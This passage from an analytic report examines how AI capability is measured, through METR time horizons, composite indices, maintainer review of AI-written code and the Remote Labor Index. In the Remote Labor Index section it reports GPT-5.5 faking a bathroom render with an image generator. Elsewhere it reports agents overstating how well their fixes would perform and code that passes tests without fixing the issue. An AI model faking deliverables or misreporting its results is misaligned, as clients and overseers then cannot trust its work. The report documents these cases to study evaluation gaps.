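$$\frac{16}{2^{2.31}} \approx 3.2 \text{ hours}$$

The middle column of the table repeats this for other success rates. The last column uses the earlier model of accumulating errors instead of the logistic curve. In that model, an agent is equally likely to fail at any point in the work.

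| Success rate required | Longest task, logistic curve | Longest task, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.3 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 14 minutes |

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the same two kinds of curve on a collection of mathematical problems. Both curves produced almost the same ranking of models and horizons of a similar size, so the choice between them makes little difference to a headline figure. At 99% reliability, however, the two columns differ by a factor of three, which matters a great deal to a company that needs that level of reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

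The 80% horizon also depends on the slope of the curve. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a slope of 1 puts the 80% horizon at 6.1 hours and a slope of 0.4 puts it at 1.4 hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon could therefore, in principle, differ fourfold in the length of task a cautious user can give them. In practice, the slopes may not differ much between models. Nguyen and Fithian found that curves with one slope for every model usually predict results on unseen tasks better than curves with separate slopes. If one slope does fit every model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and gives no further information about which models are reliable.

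An agent running GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across the whole dataset. If each run succeeded independently at the rate the fitted curves predict, all of a model's runs on a task would agree about 60% of the time, but they agreed 83% of the time. Much of the apparent randomness in a model's success on tasks of similar length therefore comes from differences between the tasks that human completion time doesn't capture.

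### A working week, and weaker judgment

By early 2026 METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models. GPT-4, from 2023, had a time horizon of about 4 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model solves nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR described even its enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". From May, METR warned readers that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

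On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements from tests of publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

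A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase in a year. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, it put the long-run doubling time at 196 days, or about a 3.6-fold increase a year. The working week also matches the range that Cotra had treated in January as an optimistic outcome for the end of 2026.

Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR chose these tasks for their relevance to automating AI research and development, where much of the work is deciding what is worth doing. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

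Models are getting better at designing evaluations, though. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is lower than what a specialist would require before adopting a design. Many capable human researchers would probably also fail to design an evaluation that METR wanted to use.

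Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, may explain the difference between coding and judgment. It has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is vague and may take months to become apparent. We can't tell from the new results whether the difference is shrinking, steady or growing. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is progress, but it can't be expressed as a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

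METR had already started to rely less on its own automatic scores. In September, METR (2026) assessed how much Claude Mythos 5.1 could contribute to AI research. It drew mainly on background information about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests itself. One required open-ended research and a written report, and another, *Language Model Conceptual Argumentation*, tested conceptual reasoning.

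### How good are the human times?

A time horizon can be only as accurate as the human times used to calculate it. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of the 228 tasks in the January suite, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. Estimates are more common among the long tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that only five of the 31 tasks METR put at eight hours or more had measured times. This is probably because long tasks take so much expert time to measure. Four attempts at a two-hour task take one working day, while four attempts at a forty-hour task take a month, and some of the people may fail. The tasks METR added in November are longer still, so this weakness is likely to affect the newest figures most.

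*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) reanalyses the results to include the uncertainty in human completion times, instead of treating each time as exact. This widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would have a much larger effect, raising or lowering every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A 16-hour horizon could then be 7 hours or 37 hours.

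METR's use of successful attempts alone also introduces a bias, which may make its official time horizons too low. If two engineers finish in 3 hours and a third gives up after 8, the recorded time is 3 hours, even though the task takes some qualified people much longer. When ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account, the models' horizons rose by 28–47%.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of these variations. This is expected, because if every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the growth rate. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours over 16 months, which is four doublings, but METR gave the longest tasks to engineers who work twice as fast as the others. A typical engineer would need 32 hours for those tasks,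 so the horizon actually doubled five times, or every 3.2 months instead of every 4. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this kind of error and has asked METR for the data.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) lists five possible sources of bias in estimates based on repeated runs: human times, runs that aren't independent, selection in how many runs each task receives, filtering of tasks according to their results, and the mix of tasks. According to the paper, METR's two public datasets share 155 tasks. Agreement between the original suite and its January successor is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate studies would be.

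The human times also come from people new to each task, so they probably overstate how long an experienced employee would need, as METR acknowledges. It defends the choice by pointing out that the agents start with no more context than the people do. That makes the comparison fair, but a firm choosing between an agent and its own engineer has to correct for the engineer's extra context. The correction varies by workplace, so METR can't supply a single figure.

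### Ten times longer may not mean ten times harder

METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, where going from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether these steps are equally large for an AI. Using METR's results for 26 AI models, they estimated how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line.

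Difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but a typical 30-minute task was hardly harder than a typical 2-minute one. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

To check that their curve wasn't just following noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from a fit to the other four. Their statistical models predicted better than the straight-line version on all twelve measures they used, although the advantage came largely from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

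This helps to explain a leap in the GPT-4 era, but it has little effect on the figures for the strongest models in the dataset, for which the different curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth either. Their more important warning is that nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in a straight line beyond a day of human work. If it flattens again between, say, 20 hours and 200, a modest improvement could extend a model's horizon from half a working week to five weeks. A steep stretch would make progress seem to stall. Nguyen and Fithian's data end with Claude Mythos in May 2026, before METR added the longer tasks, so this possibility remains open for the current trend.

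They also estimated each AI's ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$, where 1 would be an exact match on the logarithmic scale), more closely than the corrected horizons did. So METR's chart summarizes very well how models do on METR's tasks, but the conversion into hours, which made the chart famous, is less secure.

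### Clean tasks

METR says its tasks differ systematically from real work because they have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. It scored each task on sixteen "messiness" factors, features of real work that make a task less tidy. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the average task had 3.2 of the sixteen and none had more than 8. The billing fault from the first section would score fairly high because it involves an undocumented export and a finance team.

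This matters because METR's original study found that agents do worse on messier tasks. METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it, since code can pass every test and still be unfit to use. METR therefore doesn't dispute the criticism, and responds that the horizon measures a particular kind of work.

A forecaster needs to know whether messiness lowers the whole trend or makes it less steep. If the messy tasks agents can complete are always a tenth as long as the clean ones, a doubling time of 3.6 months puts messy work about a year behind clean work. If that fraction shrinks with every new model, the delay keeps growing. METR's follow-up work in other domains found similar exponential trends at very different levels, which supports a constant fraction. But those domains were also measured with benchmarks that favored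 tasks somebody could score.

METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. For scale, a 40-hour working week is two orders of magnitude longer than 24 minutes.

Outside software, the time a task takes a person isn't always a good guide to how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's attempt to extend its time-horizon method to video understanding, where task length was a poor predictor of whether an AI would succeed. They also cite an April 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same problem across a broad range of labour-market tasks. A time horizon for personnel management, for example, would then be nearly meaningless, because a model would fail at some five-minute tasks and succeed at some that take days. A plain success rate would be more informative.

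### Many benchmarks in one number

Composite indices avoid the problem by not using hours at all. The Epoch Capabilities Index borrows its method from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a single scale, on which a model has a capability $C$ and a benchmark has a difficulty $D$. In simplified form, the expected score is

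$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

where $a$ reflects how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

An invented example shows how this links models that never took the same test. Suppose model X scores 90% on benchmark 1 and 50% on benchmark 2, while model Y scores 80% on benchmark 2 and 50% on benchmark 3. If $a$ is 0.1 throughout and X has an index value of 150, the formula gives the following:

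| | Index value | Score on benchmark 1 (difficulty 128) | Score on benchmark 2 (difficulty 150) | Score on benchmark 3 (difficulty 164) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 150 | 90% | 50% | 20% (predicted) |
| Model Y | 164 | 97% (predicted) | 80% | 50% |

Without benchmark 2 to link benchmarks 1 and 3, nobody could tell whether 50% on benchmark 3 was better than 90% on benchmark 1. X and Y differ by 30 percentage points on each of benchmarks 2 and 3, but by only 7 on benchmark 1, where X already does very well.

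Epoch AI corrects scores for guessing before running the calculation. On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses gets 25%, so Epoch AI counts 25% as zero and 62.5% as a half. The estimation is now Bayesian, so it produces a best estimate and a range of plausible values for each model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that this gives better-founded uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Values can change when new results arrive, so Claude Fable 5.1 has appeared in Epoch AI's publications at both 164 and 166.

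Claude Fable 5.2 held the record in November, with a score of 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as above the earlier trend for models that reason before they answer. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that reading such results as an acceleration relies too much on the scale. As with IQ scores, the order of index values means something, but the modelling assumptions determine the size of the gaps, so the step from 115 to 130 needn't represent the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. In the formula above, the spacing comes from the assumption that scores follow this particular S-shape. Somebody could stretch the upper end of the scale, change the shape of the curves to match and predict exactly the same benchmark scores, but a steady trend would then become an accelerating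 one.

Lewis raises a serious objection to inferring from the index alone that AI progress has sped up by some factor. The objection doesn't apply to comparisons that use only the order of models, or to predictions of benchmark scores.

A single score also doesn't show what each model is good at. When GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, it had the highest mathematics score, 170. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software engineering benchmarks, so the company with the billing fault would have done better to choose Fable 5.1.

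The benchmarks behind an index vary in quality too. Epoch AI reviewed eight in October. It verified one, found three flawed and had too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Combining benchmarks dilutes unrelated flaws but not a bias that most of them share, such as one toward tidy tasks.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* shows some effort to correct that. Alongside coding and mathematics tests, it lists METR's conceptual-reasoning test, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which uses paid freelance projects. METR's time horizons are also listed, so Epoch AI's index and the time horizons, the two most quoted capability metrics, aren't independent, and their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Even a high score on this broader index doesn't guarantee that a model can do an employee's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2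 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models given tasks from Epoch AI's own work met its standard, including the two at the top of the index.

Some forecasters convert an index value into a time horizon, so the result carries the uncertainty of both measures. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons obtained this way are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures for real research tasks and 41 times as long as Google's.

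### Which work the tests cover

Most of the labour market has no equivalent of METR's suite. A March 2026 study that matched agent benchmarks to occupations found that the benchmarks concentrate heavily on programming, although most people work in other fields. Developers build benchmarks where scoring is easy, and software comes with tests already written. Mercor, a company that sells evaluation data, published its own map of benchmark coverage in October 2026. Such companies have a commercial interest in finding gaps, which is a reason to check their maps against independent ones.

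Benchmark scores are a poor basis for forecasts about occupations that no benchmark covers, and a rise in the average score may reflect progress in only a small part of the economy. Developers also tend to improve what they can measure, so progress may be slower in untested occupations. This second effect is harder to demonstrate without tests for those occupations, and general improvements in reasoning could also help with untested work.

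Even within a well-covered field, a score depends on which cases the agent can see. Software tests usually include visible cases, which the agent can use to check its work, and hidden cases, which decide the final score. On OWE-Bench, a benchmark from November 2026, scores were 64 on the visible cases and 48 on the hidden ones, so the visible cases overstated performance by a third. The same thing would happen in deployment if an agent repaired billing code until last month's invoices came out right, and the code then failed when customers changed plans in a new combination the next month.

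The agents in OWE-Bench also underestimated this gap. Hidden cases keep this problem from distorting the benchmark's score, but a company has none unless somebody writes them. A company that relies on the agent's estimate of how the repair will perform on next month's invoices will probably expect too few errors and check too little.

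## Code that passes the tests but would be rejected

Code that passes hidden tests can still be unfit to use. Researchers have measured how often this happens by grading the same code with tests and with a human reviewer.

### How SWE-bench Verified works

The largest of these comparisons uses SWE-bench Verified, long a standard benchmark for coding agents. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. Users of these projects describe faults or missing features in public notes called issues. Developers submit proposed changes, called pull requests, and maintainers decide whether to merge them into the project's code. Each benchmark problem pairs a resolved issue with the code as it was before the fix.

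The agent gets the issue and the old code and writes a fix. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, a program then runs two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass if the fix works. The other passes on the old code and should still pass if the fix hasn't broken anything those tests cover. The problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

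The original 2023 benchmark, SWE-bench, had many unfair tests, so OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of its problems, with three people reading each one. The 500 that passed this review became SWE-bench Verified in 2024. "Verified" means that people checked the problems, but nobody reads the code that agents write to solve them.

### What maintainers accepted

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes for 95 of the benchmark's issues. Two of the maintainers came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one from pytest, a testing tool. The changes came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

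The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted it or asked for revisions. Nobody told them whether a person or an AI had written it. They couldn't run their projects' automatic checks, but they knew the changes had passed a set of tests. The researchers deleted stray debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any, and both decisions favoured the AI.

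Reviewers are inconsistent, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the code is bad. To measure this, the researchers mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before or more recently. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The study therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is

$$\frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%$$

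The table applies the same calculation to the average of the five models, using the gaps METR reports. It counts any change that failed the tests as rejected.

| | AI-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the hidden tests | 58% | 100% |
| Accepted by a maintainer | 23% | 68% |
| Acceptance relative to the human baseline | 33% | 100% |

The average test score was about 35 percentage points above the acceptance rate before the adjustment and 24 points above it afterwards (25 using the rounded figures in the table). Maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI changes that passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. The adjusted rejection rate for passing changes is therefore 42%, slightly lower than the "roughly half" in METR's summary.

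The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human-written changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's published intervals don't include. The gap would be about 16 points if the true baseline were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human changes, which would make the baseline too high.

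The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it's impossible to tell whether their larger gaps reflect the project's standards or the individual reviewer's.

### Why they rejected the rest

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The mildest was poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Other changes fixed the issue but broke something else. The most serious failures passed every test but either didn't fix the issue or had bugs in the fix. In the billing job, the three kinds of failure might be a fix that duplicates an existing date function, one that breaks the accountants' export, and one that fails only in February.

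The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its failures were due only to code quality, where the older model had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's further gains were mostly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

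An acceptance rate can therefore stay flat while the code gets closer to being usable. The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being ready to merge. Even when the researchers counted 80% of the way as a pass, which about 85% of the human-written changes achieved, the AI models passed far less often than they did on the tests. Strict reviewers and missing finishing touches therefore don't fully explain the gap.

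### How much work a rejected change leaves

METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from its trial of experienced open-source developers, which had found that AI slowed them down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks alone, and its changes passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR staff reviewed 15 of the changes for five kinds of problem and considered none of them ready to merge.

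| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults in code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from core functionality, code that passed the tests was about as flawed as code that failed them. Four passing changes are too few to establish this, but the result fits the idea that tests reveal little about documentation or style.

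The tasks behind the score of zero out of 15 were harder than those in the later study, which had a much better result. Their human-written solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench sample. The reviewers also penalised missing tests, which the later study ignored, and the two projects have hundreds of contributors and strict standards. METR notes that much other software doesn't need such thorough documentation and testing, so agents may do better elsewhere.

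None of the changes was ready to merge, but those that passed the tests could still save time. METR's staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair one. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do a task from scratch. Starting from a passing draft would therefore save an average of 52 minutes, minus the time needed to instruct the agent and find the problems in its code. The repair times are subjective guesses by people who hadn't written the original code.

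### One attempt, older models and four reviewers

The agents in both studies had one attempt, whereas human developers usually get comments on their first version and revise it. A single remark such as "use the existing date function" might have been enough to fix many of the rejected changes. METR says it isn't claiming that agents can't satisfy a maintainer, and it expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems.

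This is a good reply to the argument that the March study shows agents can't write acceptable code. It is a weaker defence of the benchmark score, because the tests were run on the same single attempt. Each round of comments also takes the maintainer's time, and measures of end-to-end completion include that time.

The five models are also old now, the newest having come out in September 2025. Joel Becker, one of the study's four authors, argued that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even gaps of two to ten times close quickly, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The study also converts its results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by tests and about 8 minutes when judged by maintainers, which METR describes as roughly a sevenfold overstatement. At Becker's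 rates, acceptance by maintainers would trail test scores by roughly 8 to 17 months if both horizons grow at the same rate.

Four reviewers from three projects are a small sample for drawing conclusions about software in general. The researchers checked for some obvious problems and found that the models' test scores on the 95 issues closely matched their scores on all 500, and that maintainers became neither harsher nor more lenient as they saw more attempts at the same issue. But checks like these can't show how a company's own engineers would judge the code. A small firm that needs a fix today may accept code that scikit-learn's maintainers would reject.

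### Does acceptance rise more slowly than test scores?

Becker's argument depends on the trend, and here the evidence is poor. Across the five models, test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5. The estimate changes a great deal with the choice of data:

| Data used | How much faster test scores rose (points a year) | Standard error |
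|---|---|---|
| All models, adjusted for the human baseline | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All models, unadjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only models that were the best at their release | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 23.7 | 10.5 |

On the scikit-learn issues, acceptance rose faster than test scores. Leaving out GPT-5, which was never the best model on this benchmark, cuts the overall difference by more than half and makes it statistically indistinguishable from zero.

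The gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance can also widen in percentage points without passing code getting worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had changes that passed the tests for 30 of 95 issues (about 32%), and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out fifteen months later, had them for 63 (66%). If adjusted acceptance were always 58% of the test score, the average share in the study, the gap would grow from 13 points to 28, or nearly 12 points a year. METR measured 9.6 points a year, so the whole widening is consistent with maintainers accepting a constant share of the code that passes.

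The share of passing code that is good enough to merge would matter to a forecaster even if it were constant. A test score can't go above 100%, so once a benchmark is nearly solved, acceptance can rise much further only if that share grows. The benchmark can't measure that improvement.

Time horizons don't settle the question either:

| Model | 50% horizon, judged by tests | 50% horizon, judged by maintainers |
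|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The last column is too erratic to show a growth rate. Most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, so the fitted curves rely on extrapolation, and METR draws no confident conclusion about the trend. The study provides strong evidence that test scores overstated how much of these models' code would be accepted, but almost no evidence about whether the overstatement is growing.

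### When the tests are wrong

So far, this report has counted a failed test as a real failure. The March study did the same after maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes, covering 27 issues, and found a valid fix for only one issue.

OpenAI found many more unfair tests when it examined 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or description. Some tests required details that the issue never mentioned. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used any other name failed. Other tests covered work that the description left out. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three faults.

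The two findings are compatible, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and flawed tests should be most common among those. A fix that failed a flawed test also wasn't necessarily good. If maintainers would have accepted a tenth of the fixes that failed the tests, the adjusted gap in the March study would shrink from 24 points to about 18.

Flawed tests matter more at high scores. The flawed problems found in the audit make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that hasn't seen the answers might struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. Models can pass unfair tests if they remember the answer, and OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included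 details from the project's later release notes. In this range, a higher score may reflect memorization more than engineering ability.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates, based on an audit by AI agents and engineers, that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Many tests were again too strict, but others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. A benchmark can therefore fail good work and pass bad work, so no single correction will turn its score into an acceptance rate.

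### Results from 2026 models

Nobody appears to have repeated the maintainer review with 2026 models. METR's *Notes*, its list of research updates, included no repeat as of 16 November 2026. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also listed what would make them refuse a change. Tests and other programs check some of these criteria, and a language model judges the rest, such as readability.

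One task is to add a function that prints warnings, for use throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, so the code would pass an ordinary test. It failed the maintainer's criteria because anyone who later changed where the function sends its messages would split the warning in two.

In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. A change scores zero if it breaks any essential requirement, and otherwise scores up to 100% for quality, so Claude Opus 5.5 must have met all the essential requirements in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and probably more. Maintainers deliberately made these tasks difficult, so comparing this score with the 33% from METR's study doesn't measure progress. The scores suggest that the best models of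 autumn 2026 still often wrote code that a maintainer would reject, at least on hard tasks. However, Cognition has a commercial interest in coding looking unsolved, and no live maintainer reviewed each result.

Merge decisions in real projects avoid both of those problems but have others. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics mattered most to whether a change was merged, for human and AI-written changes alike. A rising merge rate could therefore mean that more trusted developers had started to use agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that merge rates rose over time for new functions and user interfaces but fell in several other categories of work, possibly because reviewers had become stricter.

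Maintainers can also be too lenient. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make slow code faster. Only one fix in nine included a performance test, and the tests accompanying most merged fixes also passed on the old, slow code, so they gave no evidence that the fixes had worked. FrontierCode guards against this by requiring an agent's tests to fail on the original code. A busy maintainer may skip this check, so even merged code may not do what the agent said it did.

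## Tests made of whole paid projects and workdays

The maintainers who rejected code that passed its tests were judging fairly small changes in one trade. Several newer tests use whole jobs from many trades, such as drawing a floor plan with renders or updating a company's records across several programs. The best agent score has risen from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year on one of these tests, and from 9.9% to 53.9% in about seven months on another.

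### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from 240 projects that professionals had already finished. According to *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who sold samples of their past work for $41 on average. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects took over 100 hours or cost thousands of dollars.

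An agent gets the client's brief and input files and has to return finished files. In one project, the client wants a 3D model and photorealistic images of an existing engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Three human graders each compare the agent's version with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. A project passes if the majority votes yes. The organisers use "automation rate" for the share of projects that pass, but it is an acceptance rate, with graders standing in for the client.

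To pass, the agent's work has to satisfy the brief as well as the professional's did, which is a fairly strict standard. A client might accept slightly worse work for a tenth of the price, but the graders' scale has no clear rating for it.

| Date | Best agent | Projects accepted (of 240) | Automation rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% | Up to $30 a project |
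| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% | Anthropic's Cowork scaffold |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | Up to 24 hours and $150 a project, with an AI critic |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% | "High" effort setting |

The first agents tested on the Remote Labor Index had a budget of $30 (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*), one hour, and little of the software they needed (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*). The organisers then extended the time limit and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored under 4%.

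The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a bigger overhaul of the test set-up for the July results. Each model ran in its own developer's coding tool, on a Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its computing costs more. Both the models and the set-up changed, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% came from the models. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also ran in the new set-up and reached only 6.3% and 8.3%.

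Fable 5's score has also fallen slightly. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the score was 16.1% when US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. The current 15.8% matches 38 passes out of 240, so about three of the remaining 22 projects must have passed.

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The results table in *Claude Fable 5.2* gives it 41.3%, against 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. All four percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240, so the set of projects has probably stayed the same. Unless Anthropic gave Fable 5.2 a much better set-up than the others, the model itself accounts for most of the jump from 17.9%. With 240 projects, the sampling error is about six points either way,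 which is too small to explain a 20-point lead, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only one project.

Scale Labs ran the human grading for the July results, but it's less clear who graded the November work. Anthropic doesn't name the graders in its table and refers readers to the model's system card for the method. It marks one robotics test as run internally but doesn't mark the RLI that way, which is a weak hint that outsiders did the grading.

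Pass rates depend heavily on the grader. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on older models until it matched the human pass rate of about 3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive bathroom render. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file and seeing that the actual 3D model was crude and untextured.

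Human graders may also become less reliable. Mazeika and colleagues report that their graders agreed 94.4% of the time in 2025. This is weak evidence of good judgment because the agents failed nearly every project, and two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. The best agent now passes about two-fifths of the projects, so there are probably many more borderline cases.

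### Agents' Last Exam

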